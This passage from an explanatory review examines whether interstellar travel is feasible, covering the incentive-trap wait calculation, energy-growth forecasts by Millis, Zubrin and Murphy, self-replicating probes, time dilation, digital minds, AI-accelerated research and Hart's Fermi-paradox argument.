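If speed itself grew by 1.4% a year, the trip would take 72 years, half of Kennedy's figure. The numbers fit if the 1.4% is growth in energy. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so speed grows at half the rate of energy, or 0.7% a year, and doubles every century. A passage from the paper on Centauri Dreams uses this doubling time. The starting speed is 150 km/s, at which the trip would take 12,000 years. With those inputs:

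- 1/g = 100 ÷ ln 2 = 144 years
- wait = 144 × ln(12,000 ÷ 144) = 638 years

| Years of waiting | Length of trip | Arrival, in years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 200 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| 400 | 750 | 1,150 |
| 600 | 188 | 788 |
| 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 700 | 94 | 794 |
| 800 | 47 | 847 |

Missing the best departure date by a century delays arrival by only 44 years if the ship leaves too early and 28 years if it leaves too late. Leaving many centuries too early causes a much longer delay.

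The starting speed is optimistic, at nine times that of Voyager 1. Starting from Voyager 1's speed would add 314 years to the wait.

Kennedy thought the calculation would matter most to rival groups racing to settle the same planet. He also inferred that travellers who left at the wrong time and found the planet empty when they arrived would know that growth at home had slowed or stopped, and that they would be alone for a long while.

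Kennedy defended the assumption of steady growth by pointing out how well growth has survived disasters. Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) summarises his examples. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, and the population did not recover until about 1600. But within about 150 years of the plague, Europeans had better ships, double-entry bookkeeping and a route to America. The site's author, Paul Gilster, who trained as a medievalist, found this optimism hard to accept. Kennedy also warned travellers not to wait for a breakthrough, because he regarded inventions as part of the overall growth rate, not an addition to it.

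His examples support steady growth in wealth and trade better than in spacecraft speed, because an economy can grow for centuries without anyone building a faster probe.

The formula also assumes that growth continues while people wait. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that if every computer customer had waited for a better machine, the sales that paid for better machines would have collapsed. In 1982 he had run a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and a $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. Starship engines have few customers apart from interstellar missions, so the objection is stronger for them than for computers. Kennedy replied that he was not telling Columbus to wait for the jet airliner, only calculating the quickest arrival for a given rate of growth. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't explain what produces the growth.

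### Heller's 211 years of speed records

The astronomer René Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated growth from the speeds of vehicles. He started with the first steam locomotive, which managed about 1 metre per second in 1804, and ended with Voyager 1, which was travelling at 17,000 metres per second in 2015. An increase of 17,000 times in 211 years amounts to 4.72% a year, or a doubling every 15 years. (Heller compares this with a 1.4% growth in speed that he attributes to Kennedy, though Kennedy's 145-year trip implies half that.)

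If speeds grow 4.72% a year, waiting for a faster ship stops being worthwhile once a ship can reach its target in about 22 years (1/g). For Alpha Centauri, Heller puts the threshold at 19.6% of the speed of light, just below Breakthrough Starshot's planned 20%.

Speed cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, so Heller modelled growth in the craft's kinetic energy instead. The two methods agree at low speeds, but at high speeds each extra joule adds less speed, so waiting for a faster craft stops being worthwhile sooner. The correction is small for Alpha Centauri but grows with distance. For a star system 16.6 light-years away, the threshold above which waiting no longer helps is 57% of the speed of light.

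If speeds kept growing at the historical rate, they would reach 1% of the speed of light in about 2127 and 20% in 2191. Starshot's target date of about 2040 was therefore some 150 years ahead of the trend. Heller calculated that if Starshot began operating within 45 years and kept improving at the historical rate, probes could reach the ten nearest bright star systems within a century.

Heller's 4.72% annual growth in speed requires the energy per kilogram to grow by 9.7% a year, several times as fast as the world's energy use has grown. Reaching 0.2c takes about 12 million times as much energy per kilogram as reaching Voyager 1's speed. Shrinking the craft from Voyager 1's 723 kg to the ten grams of Heller's sail means the total energy would have to rise only about 170 times. This doesn't help a crewed mission, because people can't be made 72,000 times lighter.

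### The record since Voyager 1

The top speed of probes leaving the solar system has not grown in the 46 years since Voyager 1 began coasting in 1980. New Horizons, launched 26 years later, is slower. If the top speed had grown by 4.72% a year, a probe leaving today would travel at about 140 km/s.

Heller's curve hides this plateau because he listed Voyager 1's speed under 2015. Readers pointed this out in the comments on Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), and one wrote that nothing had supported the exponential trend for forty years. Even if the curve restarts in 2015, it gives a speed of 28 km/s by now.

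NASA's Solar Probe Plus, which Heller also plotted, had a planned top speed of 195 km/s. But it gains that speed by falling towards the Sun and loses it on the way out, so it could not use that speed to travel to another star.

The start of the curve is doubtful too. A horse can gallop at about 20 metres per second over a short distance, as another reader noted, and horses were galloping long before 1804. If the curve starts at 20 metres per second instead of 1, growth falls to 3.2% a year, and the curve reaches 0.2c in about 2270 instead of 2191. Another reader thought the whole method mistaken, because the speed of each kind of transport rises quickly and then levels off. On that view, chemical rockets have levelled off, and the next rise requires a new kind of engine.

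Heller did not claim that the trend would continue, and warned that small changes in the growth rate greatly change the forecast dates. The plateau is strong evidence against treating growth in speed as automatic. It doesn't prove that engineers were unable to do better, because nobody has paid for a mission whose purpose was to leave the solar system as fast as possible.

### Millis's estimate from energy

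Marc Millis (2010), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, left speed records aside and asked when the world would have enough energy. His estimate has three inputs:

- **Growth.** World energy production grew by an average of 1.89% a year between 1980 and 2007, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points.
- **Share.** In 1985, the peak year, Space Shuttle launches used 1.3 millionths of the energy the United States consumed. Millis assumed that the whole world would give the same share to a starship for one year.
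- **Mission.** He considered a colony ship for 500 people and a robotic probe, counting only the energy of motion.

The next table gives the results in terawatts (TW), or trillions of watts. The world now uses about 19 TW. The range comes from raising and lowering the growth rate by one standard deviation.

| | Colony ship | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 25,000 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Speed | 42 km/s | 0.06c |
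| Energy of motion | 2.3 × 10^16 joules | 3.3 × 10^18 joules, including braking |
| World power needed | 550 TW | 81,000 TW |
| Date | 2196 | 2463 |
| Range | 2106 to 4220 | 2247 to 7343 |

The often-quoted date of about 2200 from this work is for the colony ship, which has no particular destination. Its speed of 42 km/s is just enough to escape the Sun from the Earth's distance. Millis chose it as a lifeboat for a threatened humanity. The craft that reaches another star is the probe, which takes 71 years to get to Alpha Centauri and stops there. Its date slips to 2566 if it uses a rocket with an exhaust speed of 0.03c instead of a perfectly efficient drive.

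World energy use has risen by only about 1% a year since Millis's data ended. At that rate, his method would give a date of about 2360 for the colony ship and about 2860 for the perfectly efficient probe.

The share of the world's energy given to the probe has an even larger effect. At Millis's growth rate, each tenfold increase in that share brings the launch forward by 123 years. If the world gave the probe a thousandth of its energy for one year, instead of about a millionth, the date would move from 2463 to about 2107. Saving energy for ten years instead of one would also bring the launch forward by more than a century, although Millis thought the difference would be only a few years. His dates therefore depend on the energy people are willing to give the probe as much as on the energy they have.

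Millis was reassured that two earlier studies had also found interstellar flight to be about two centuries away. Dyson reached that figure in 1968 from economic growth, and Brice Cassenti reached it in 1982 from speeds. But if the first missions were 200 years away in 1968, they should have been about 160 years away by 2010. The agreement is less impressive because the three studies predict different dates.

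### Zubrin's more hopeful extrapolation

In a conversation that Beckstead recorded, Robert Zubrin, an engineer who founded the Mars Society, said that if energy use keeps growing as it has over the last few hundred years, there will be enough energy for interstellar missions in about 200 years. Known physics would allow speeds of a few percent of the speed of light, and he thought a spacecraft could then reach the nearest stars within decades. That requires the upper end of his range, since a trip to Proxima at 3% of the speed of light would take 142 years.

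Zubrin gave no growth rate, but his claim can be tested with assumed rates. A 100,000-tonne ship at 0.05c has a kinetic energy of 1.1 × 10^22 joules, or about 19 years of the world's present energy use. After 200 years of growth at 2.3%, the world would use a hundred times as much energy, and the ship's kinetic energy would equal about ten weeks of use. After 200 years at 1%, it would equal two and a half years of use.

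At the faster rate, there would be enough energy for a starship. Zubrin is more hopeful than Millis mainly because he asks whether humanity could power a starship, while Millis asks when a starship would use no larger a share of energy than the Shuttle did. Ten weeks of the world's energy is about 150,000 times the share that Millis allowed.

### Murphy's limit on growth

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that energy growth of this kind has to stop. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011), he noted that energy use in the United States had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650. For his projection, he started from a world total of 12 TW and used a lower rate of 2.3%, at which energy use grows tenfold every century.

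Murphy first estimated how much solar power the Earth could supply. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, land covers 28% of the globe, and he assumed panels that were 20% efficient. Covering all the land with them would yield about 7,000 TW, some 600 times what people used in 2011. If demand grew by 2.3% a year, it would reach that level in under 280 years.

A different source of energy would not help for long, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to get hotter. After 400 years of growth at 2.3%, human energy use would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 122,000 TW, so the Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, the average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to roughly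 70°C. *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (Resilience, 2011), a follow-up post, points out that this applies to every technology.

Murphy's limit is a serious problem for some of the forecasts. Kennedy's ship travels at 83 times his starting speed, so it needs nearly 7,000 times the energy per kilogram. If the world's energy use grew by the same factor from its 2006 level, it would reach about 100,000 TW, most of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Millis's probe needs a world that uses 81,000 TW, but his colony ship needs only 550 TW, which is well below the limit. Millis's figure for the sunlight reaching the Earth is about an eighth of the true value.

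The usual reply is that people can gather energy in space and use it there. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as the Earth receives, and heat from a laser or an engine in space need not reach the ground. Carl Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii argued in 1966 that even slow growth would eventually push a civilisation to rebuild its planetary system to catch more of its star's light. They claimed that with growth of a third of a percent a year, energy demand would reach 100,000 times the sunlight falling on the Earth within 2,500 years. Their arithmetic was wrong, because that rate multiplies demand only about 4,000 times, but a slightly higher rate would reach the level they claimed.

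Expanding into space would raise the limit on energy growth but not remove it. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, humanity would be using the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years. The reply also depends on a large industry in space, which would have to exist before the starships it was meant to power.

But starships don't require endless growth. A civilisation that stopped growing at Murphy's 7,000 TW would produce 2.2 × 10^23 joules a year. The 100,000-tonne ship's kinetic energy at 0.1c is a fifth of that, so accelerating it would take at least two and a half months of output. Murphy's argument is strong against forecasts that need growth to continue for many centuries, but it does little to show that the energy for an interstellar voyage will never exist.

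### How the dates depend on the growth rate

The table below applies the wait calculation to Proxima Centauri, starting from a 75,000-year trip at Voyager 1's speed. The 0.7% rate is Kennedy's and the 4.7% rate is Heller's. All dates are in years from now.

| Yearly growth in speed | Departure | Length of trip | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 1,604 | 289 | 1,893 |
| 0.7% | 902 | 144 | 1,046 |
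| 1.4% | 501 | 72 | 573 |
| 4.7% | 177 | 22 | 199 |
| 0.7% for 100 years, then 4.7% | 262 | 22 | 284 |
| 0.7% for 100 years, then none | 100 | 37,500 | 37,600 |

Halving Kennedy's growth rate delays the departure by 700 years, and doubling it brings the departure forward by 400. The starting speed has less effect because the formula uses only its logarithm. At 0.7% growth, a single invention that made every ship ten times as fast would shorten the wait by 332 years, less than doubling the growth rate would.

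The last two rows begin with the same century of slow growth, and people living through it could not tell from the trend which row they were in. If growth then jumps, a ship that left in year 99 will be overtaken very early in its 38,000-year voyage, but if growth stops, waiting any longer gains nothing.

Taken literally, the record since 1980 shows zero growth, so the best choice under the formula would be to leave today and arrive in 75,000 years. Almost no one would do that. A mission planner would rather try to restart growth by building a better engine, an option the formula does not include.

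Millis lists other cases in which the trap doesn't arise. Travellers with no particular destination don't care who arrives first, and neither does anyone who launches a probe to improve the technology. Much longer human lives would make a slow trip more acceptable. The wait calculation is useful to people who want to arrive first, which may not be the goal of the first interstellar mission.

### What the forecasts assume

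All these forecasts assume steady growth. The history of transport looks more like a series of jumps and plateaus, so an average across two centuries is a poor guide to the next fifty years. Murphy points out in Do the Math's *You Call this Progress?* that anyone who predicted in 1965 that the United States would be unable to launch people into space fifty years later would have seemed mad, but would have been right. No one travelled as far as the Moon between 1972 and the flight of Artemis II.

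The forecasts also don't account for a sudden change in who does the research. Their growth rates come from periods when humans did all of it, and could be much too low if AI takes over a large part. Energy supplies could physically grow far faster than 2% a year. The limit for an economy that runs on solar panels is how quickly a panel can generate the energy used to make it, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* illustrates this with a panel that takes ten days. Growth near that limit would make every date in this section obsolete, although it would very soon reach Murphy's heat limit on Earth.

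Finally, a plan to wait needs institutions that last as long as the wait, to keep the aim alive, fund the research that produces the growth, and launch at the right moment. Kennedy's wait is 635 years. Counting back that far from 2006 gives 1371, and few organisations from that time still exist. One of Gilster's readers doubted that anyone can make such a plan today. He argued that people not yet born will decide for themselves whether to go, so for people alive now, deciding to wait several centuries is the same as deciding to do nothing.

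## Arguments from machines, longer lives and advanced AI

Premise 3 is that no foreseeable technology will shorten the trip or let humans survive it. Two answers are faster ships and a different kind of traveller. A machine needs no air or farmland, a person who did not age could outlast a voyage of centuries, and a mind that ran as software could pause until it arrived. AI might also bring the first voyage closer by doing research that humans are expected to do in forecasts based on past growth.

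### Beckstead's review

In 2014 Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a review for the Global Priorities Project on whether humans will eventually be able to settle other star systems. He assumed unlimited time and no major catastrophe, and considered settlements that could survive without the Earth. Beckstead had argued in his doctoral thesis that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important, partly because people might settle the stars. Some correspondents had replied that there was no reasonable chance of that. He didn't think his argument depended on space settlement, but he wanted to check whether they were right.

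He spent 36 hours on the project and interviewed four people: Stross, Zubrin, the NASA scientist Geoffrey Landis, and Anders Sandberg, a colleague at the institute. Only Stross was pessimistic. Sandberg and Zubrin thought only new physics could make settlement impossible. Landis thought there might be unidentified obstacles, and was not sure anyone could build machines that work for centuries or millennia.

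Beckstead found several books and papers by people who thought interstellar settlement possible, but none arguing it was impossible in principle, and he believed he would have found any important ones. He admitted this might be a selection effect, since enthusiasts are more likely to write books on the subject, but gave three reasons to think this was only part of the explanation. According to Landis, most researchers in nearby fields had not thought about the question and had no view. The sceptical articles in the press were poor, and those that raised weightlessness as a problem never mentioned spinning the ship. Stephen Hawking's remarks on settling space had also drawn so much attention that a sceptic with a good argument would probably have publicised it.

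The first reason is weak, because people who have not considered a question provide no evidence about the answer. The search also missed some opponents, including von Hoerner in 1962 and Singal and Singal in 2013. Their arguments concern fast trips and do little to rule out a slow, one-way probe. So Beckstead's conclusion may be right, but a lack of scholarly opposition is not a good reason to believe it.

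Stross's view that uploads or advanced AI would make settlement feasible is more telling because he is generally pessimistic. According to Beckstead's notes, he thought settlement could then spread at close to the speed of light. According to the review, he also thought advanced AI and robotics would make settlement likely. But he was not sure that either uploading or advanced AI was possible, even in principle. For example, if the mind depends on analogue or quantum processes, a digital computer might be unable to run one. AI has advanced so far since 2014 that his doubt about it is now much harder to maintain, but his doubt about uploading still stands, since nobody has copied a human mind into a computer.

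Beckstead thought building a civilisation on arrival was the least certain step. His intuition was that machines able to do nearly everything humans do could manage it, even somewhere very hostile, but he acknowledged that people with different assumptions would need more convincing.

### Spreading by self-replicating probe

A self-replicating probe would build copies of itself from material at its destination, so its makers would have to pay for only the first one. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory of such machines. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) summarises how one could work. One machine copies a set of instructions, and a second follows them to build another pair of machines. The new pair can then use the copied instructions to repeat the process. This proves that self-replication is logically possible, but not that anyone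 can build such a machine from rock and metal.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how humans could use such probes to reach millions of other galaxies. They wanted to show that aliens could easily have reached our galaxy, which makes the absence of visitors more puzzling. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that people can automate any task they can perform. They expect self-replicating machines and AI within the next few millennia, not necessarily soon.

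The scheme begins with energy. Machines on Mercury would lay out one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun. There it would become more collectors, which would beam power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply the following growth over the first five years:

- One square kilometre at Mercury's distance receives 9 billion watts, of which 3 billion reach the mines as useful power.
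- A tenth of that power lifts 33 kg a second off the planet, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years.
- Half of that material becomes collectors weighing 3.92 kg per square metre, enough for about 670 square kilometres.

Six rounds of growth at this rate would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation takes 31 years to use up Mercury, with most of the planet consumed in the last four. The exact rate matters less than whether machines can do all the work without people. If the area grew tenfold in each round, the job would still take only about 83 years.

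Armstrong and Sandberg would launch each probe with a coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that pulls the probe along, or with a laser or particle beam. Even at a million times the acceleration of gravity on Earth, a coilgun would need a track 1.4 million km long, nearly four times the distance to the Moon, to bring a probe to half the speed of light.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the part of the probe that copies itself would weigh 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They say only that this figure does not seem unreasonable, and they base it partly on the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and contains what it needs to build a tree that makes more acorns. They take their upper limit of 500 tonnes from a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would need 500 years to make a copy.

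The probe must carry its own means of braking. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a rocket, which could use any of three fuels:

| Fuel for braking | Launch speed | Launch mass, with a 30-gram replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg |

They concede that the fission figure may be their least cautious. Another problem is that a chain reaction in uranium-235 needs nearly a kilogram of the metal even in the best arrangement, so a fission engine could not keep running until only 30 grams of the craft were left.

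They would send spare probes to make up for those lost to dust. Each probe would fold up so that only one square centimetre faced the dust ahead, and could survive an impact with the energy of a grenade. At 0.99c, 40 probes per galaxy should be enough for at least one to arrive, and at the lower speeds two should be enough. These figures are for the space between galaxies, which is much emptier than the space between stars. In MIRI's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), Sandberg said that the number of spares needed grows exponentially with distance, so a long trip also requires shielding. He thought good enough shielding was achievable, but his group's analysis was informal and unpublished.

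A probe that arrived would land on an asteroid or planet, build more machines, and eventually surround its new star with collectors. It would then send probes to the other stars in that galaxy. Two or three generations of replicators would be enough to reach nearly every star.

The "six hours" in the title is how long the collectors around the Sun would take to power the launch of all the fusion probes, about 1.5 billion. With the 500-tonne replicator, the same launches would take 11,400 years.

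The table compares the fission version of each step with the nearest thing that people have built or tested.

| Step | What the scheme needs | Nearest existing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Machines that turn Mercury into solar collectors | Solar panels on spacecraft, but no soft landing on Mercury |
| Launch | 35 tonnes accelerated to 0.5c | Electromagnetic guns that fire a few kilograms at 2 or 3 km/s |
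| Replicator | A 30-gram machine that can build factories | Seeds and bacteria, but no machine |
| Braking | An exhaust velocity of 0.04c | Reactor-heated rockets with an exhaust of about 10 km/s |
| Dust | A tough, folding probe, and a spare | Computer simulations of shields |
| Copying | A complete copy made from raw rock | 3D printers on the space station, using material from Earth |

Solar power is the only major part of the scheme that already works in space, and nobody has used it to build more solar collectors there. The scheme is good evidence that known physics permits self-replicating probes, but it gives little indication of when anyone could build one.

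A trip to Proxima Centauri would not require dismantling a planet. With the fusion engine that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a probe weighing about 1,600 tonnes at launch could slow a 500-tonne replicator from 0.1c. At that speed, the whole probe would have 7.5 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, or about 15 months of the world's present energy use. The 100,000-tonne crewed ship would need 60 times as much energy to reach 0.1c, even without counting fuel for braking.

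### Time dilation

Time dilation makes a fast trip shorter for the traveller. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, give the standard formula:

- time on the ship = time on Earth × √(1 − v²/c²)

At 0.99c the square root is 0.14, so a trip to Proxima that lasts 4.3 years by clocks on Earth would last about seven months on board. The table gives results for other speeds, ignoring the time needed to speed up and slow down.

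| Speed | Years on Earth | Years on the ship | Energy per kilogram, relative to 0.1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 42.5 | 42.3 | 1 |
| 0.5c | 8.5 | 7.4 | 31 |
| 0.9c | 4.7 | 2.1 | 260 |
| 0.99c | 4.3 | 0.6 | 1,200 |

At 0.1c, time dilation saves the crew 11 weeks. It becomes useful only at speeds that require hundreds of times as much energy.

Time dilation has a greater effect on longer journeys. Reiss and Feng cite Carl Sagan's calculation that a ship accelerating constantly at 1 g could reach the centre of the Galaxy in 21 years of ship time. But even a perfect antimatter rocket would need a mass ratio of about 700 million to get there and stop. By the time travellers returned, tens of thousands of years would have passed on Earth.

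Reiss and Feng suggest that a whole civilisation could avoid this separation by moving together. If everyone lived on ships travelling so fast that their clocks ran 10,000 times slower, a trip across the Galaxy would take them about ten years. They estimate that the civilisation would need the power output of a star.

### Longer lives

Life extension would help at lower speeds, where time dilation barely reduces how much passengers age. Someone who left Earth at 25 on a 425-year voyage would have to live to 450 to arrive. No existing treatment comes close to stopping ageing, but if medicine could do so and hold the risk of death at one in 1,000 a year, roughly that of a young adult today, about 65% of the passengers would survive the trip.

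Longer lives would make a slow ship more attractive because the crew would not need to have children on the way, which avoids inbreeding and the problem of people being born aboard without their consent. But the ship would not be much lighter, because the crew would still need food, air and gravity for four centuries, as well as heavy shielding. Without that shielding, each of them would receive 250 to 320 times the radiation that NASA allows in a career.

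### Frozen embryos

Frozen embryos weigh almost nothing and need no food. Stross proposed something similar for his 2,000 kg capsule, in which a lone astronaut would supervise machines that grew settlers in an artificial womb. No artificial womb has yet carried a human embryo to birth.

Raising the children may be harder than growing them. Hein and Baxter write that the probe would have to build a habitat from local materials before raising the first generation without adult humans. They cite a proposal by Crowl and colleagues to use androids as parents, but call it perhaps optimistic, because nobody fully understands what children gain from other people. Some of these benefits are biological, such as the bacteria in and on the body, many of which children may pick up from those around them.

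In the 1970s a group of deaf children in Nicaragua developed their own sign language, which is a little evidence of what children can create for themselves. But those children lived among adults, and the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicts that a group raised without any would develop pathologically and die out. The consent objection to generation ships therefore applies more strongly to children raised by machines. The designers would also have to choose which values the machines taught.

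A less drastic plan is to send machines ahead of people. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) proposes missions in which AI probes build colonies on a planet or in space before humans arrive. This would make it easier to build an industrial society from scratch, but the people would still have to survive the trip.

### Digital minds

A digital mind could be paused during the trip, so it would experience no time between departure and arrival, and the ship would not need life support. Centauri Dreams (2014) surveyed ways to use uploaded minds for starflight. Interest in the idea was high at the time, partly because of the Human Brain Project, a European effort with a planned budget of more than a billion euros to simulate the brain. That project ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain.

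A mind would take far less mass to store than to run. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of the connections in one brain would fill about 100 terabytes, and a gram of DNA could in principle hold more than a million such records. In 2018 Hein and Baxter estimated that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in the 2050s. A light probe might therefore carry stored minds and build the computers to run them when it arrived.

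Once a receiver was in place, later travellers could make the trip as signals, at the speed of light. Hein and Baxter propose this for AI systems, which could move between probes around different stars. It would require far better transmitters than those planned for probes. At 266 bits per second, the rate calculated for a 100-watt laser at Proxima, sending one 100-terabyte mind would take 95,000 years, longer than Voyager 1 would take to cover the distance.

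### Minds that think faster

The stars might also seem farther away to digital minds than they do to us. Electronic circuits work about a million times as fast as neurons. In a LessWrong post, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, Jacob Cannell calculated that a mind running at that speed would experience a year every 30 seconds. Light would seem to move at 300 metres per second, about the speed of a jet airliner. A 42.5-year trip to Proxima would feel like 42.5 million years.

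Keith Henson, an engineer and early campaigner for space settlement, reaches a similar conclusion in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. For a mind sped up a million times, a reply from a craft ten light-years away would take 20 million subjective years. Henson expects that people will compete to think faster and will crowd together so that they can talk without delay. He calculates that 28 million minds running at that speed could share a sphere 300 metres across, which he would sink in the deep ocean for cooling. He doubts that such people would spread even as far as the Moon.

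Cannell objects on economic grounds that money spent on a starship could instead buy faster and denser computers at home, which would pay off much sooner. On this view, starships become a worse investment the more a civilisation speeds up.

Readers of both pieces raised good objections. A digital mind could sleep through the trip, run more slowly, or have more patience than a human. Computers at home will eventually reach physical limits, after which further growth requires more matter and energy. The strongest objection is that even if nearly every fast-thinking community stays at home, a few that choose to expand could end up occupying most of the available space.

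The arguments from speed are therefore a reason to expect many digital minds to stay at home, but not all of them. Those that left would be even more cut off from their society than Sagan's astronauts, because during a 43-year trip, a home society running a million times as fast as ours would live through 43 million years of its own history.

### A century of progress in a decade

AI could also make interstellar exploration possible sooner by speeding up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

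Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The amount of research that AI could do was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025, because each unit of computing power could run ten times as many AI systems as a year earlier, and companies had 2.5 times as much computing power. AI started from a low level, but once it matches the whole human research effort, total effort should grow at close to the AI rate. According to the paper, this will probably happen within two decades.

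Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, the paper estimates that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. In its conservative scenario, effort grows 10 million-fold.

The main objection is that thinking is only part of research. One reader of Henson's essay wrote that faster minds would "still have to cope with slow reality" to do experiments and build things. Laboratories, test plants and factories also cost money and take time to construct. Forethought's paper accepts that these would slow progress, but offers several replies:

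- **Experiments.** AI could design each experiment extremely well, reuse old data, and replace some tests with simulations.
- **Construction.** AI could direct human workers at first, and robots could later take over.
- **Capital.** The rewards for investing in equipment would be so large that much more money would flow into it.

The paper adds that progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computing could make up for slow ones in particle physics. To allow for these obstacles, it also raises the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the growth in its conservative scenario.

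These replies make faster overall progress plausible, but they are weaker for starships. The world could have its century of progress and still lack a fusion rocket, because building one depends on large machines and physical tests. Testing whether a probe lasts 43 years would take 43 years, unless engineers find a reliable way to simulate wear.

AI could still make the arrival date much earlier. Kennedy's ships get faster by about 0.7% a year and, by the wait calculation, would reach Proxima in 1,046 years. If AI made speed grow ten times as fast, at 7% a year, the best time to leave would be in 122 years, and the ship would arrive 14 years later.

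According to Forethought's paper, AI will probably match the human research effort within two decades and could do so within a few years. Although that difference matters a great deal for AI policy, it matters very little for a voyage that other forecasts place centuries away.

For interstellar travel, the bigger uncertainty is how long it would take to develop an industry that can build a starship once an AI can design one.

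### Robots and the self-sufficient factory

In its paper, Forethought expects that industry to grow quickly too. Once AI and robots can replace nearly all human labour, factories could build more factories without waiting for workers, and output might double every few years or even every few months. Seven doublings would multiply the world's energy use by 128. Bringing the 100,000-tonne ship to 0.1c would then take seven months' worth of world energy use instead of 75 years' worth. Forethought expects growth to start gradually, because humans would have to help build the first capable robots.

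AI is further along than robots. It often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In early 2025 the paper compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", but said they were improving rapidly. It also said that surgical robots controlled by humans can be gentler and more precise than human hands. One such system can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. The main challenges the paper named were teaching robots to move as flexibly as people do and producing them cheaply.

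Robots have also begun to help make robots. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, reports that UBTECH has started production at a plant in Liuzhou designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Robots there currently assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, a more limited role than the headline's phrase "robots build robots" implies.

A self-sufficient factory would have to mine and refine its materials, make every part of its machines, generate its own power and repair itself. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, examined how close a small spacecraft could come to this with current or near-term technology. They estimate that a probe weighing under 100 kg could reproduce 70% of its mass, mainly by 3D printing. It would have to bring microchips and other small electronic parts from Earth.

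The missing 30% matters greatly for an interstellar probe. A probe carrying enough chips for 100 copies could make only 100, so the exponential growth that makes self-replication attractive would stop. Borgue and Hein think such probes would still be worthwhile for missions within the solar system that need more than about a dozen craft.

Power is another gap, since the probe would need nuclear fuel between the stars and replacing it from asteroids would be laborious. Asteroids contain only 0.1 to 0.35 parts per million of the necessary elements, so extracting a kilogram would mean processing 3,000 to 10,000 tonnes of rock. Uranium would then need enriching.

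Borgue and Hein also thought that the AI of 2020 could not run a large self-replicating operation. That obstacle has shrunk the most since they wrote. Better AI could also replace some of the specialists that Stross thinks an industrial society needs, but a self-replicating factory would still need their equipment. Existing self-replicating robots assemble their copies from prefabricated parts. Even on Earth, with engineers and spare parts nearby, no factory can yet make a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

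## Astronomical evidence from the absence of visitors

If interstellar travel is possible, an older civilization may already have managed it. Many of the Galaxy's stars are billions of years older than the Sun, yet astronomers have found no alien visitors, abandoned machines or signals. Scientists call this the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. One possible answer is that no technology, human or alien, can carry travellers or machines between the stars. If that is correct, it would support premise 3 in its strongest form.

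### Hart's argument

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) turned Fermi's question into an argument. He began with what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He then considered four explanations that allow for other civilisations in the Galaxy.

One explanation for the absence of visitors is that space travel is too difficult. Hart replied that a fusion rocket could reach a tenth of the speed of light and stop again with about nine times its own weight in fuel, and that aliens might live for thousands of years anyway. He was too quick to dismiss the dangers of cosmic rays and weightlessness. He thought the Apollo and Skylab missions had shown that neither prevented space travel, but the longest of those flights lasted 84 days.

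Another explanation for the absence of visitors is that aliens choose not to come, or destroy themselves in wars before they can. They might prefer contemplation, or they might keep the Earth as a nature reserve (the zoo hypothesis). Hart replied that any such explanation has to hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history. If 10,000 civilisations each had a 99% chance of staying at home, about 100 would still set out.

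Lack of time is unlikely to explain the absence of alien visitors. Hart calculated that settlers spreading from star to star at a tenth of the speed of light would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused between voyages. Any species that started more than two million years ago should therefore be here. Two million years is only one five-thousandth of the Galaxy's age, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first two spacefaring species had arisen that close together.

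Finally, they may have come and gone. That still leaves the question of why nobody else came later and stayed.

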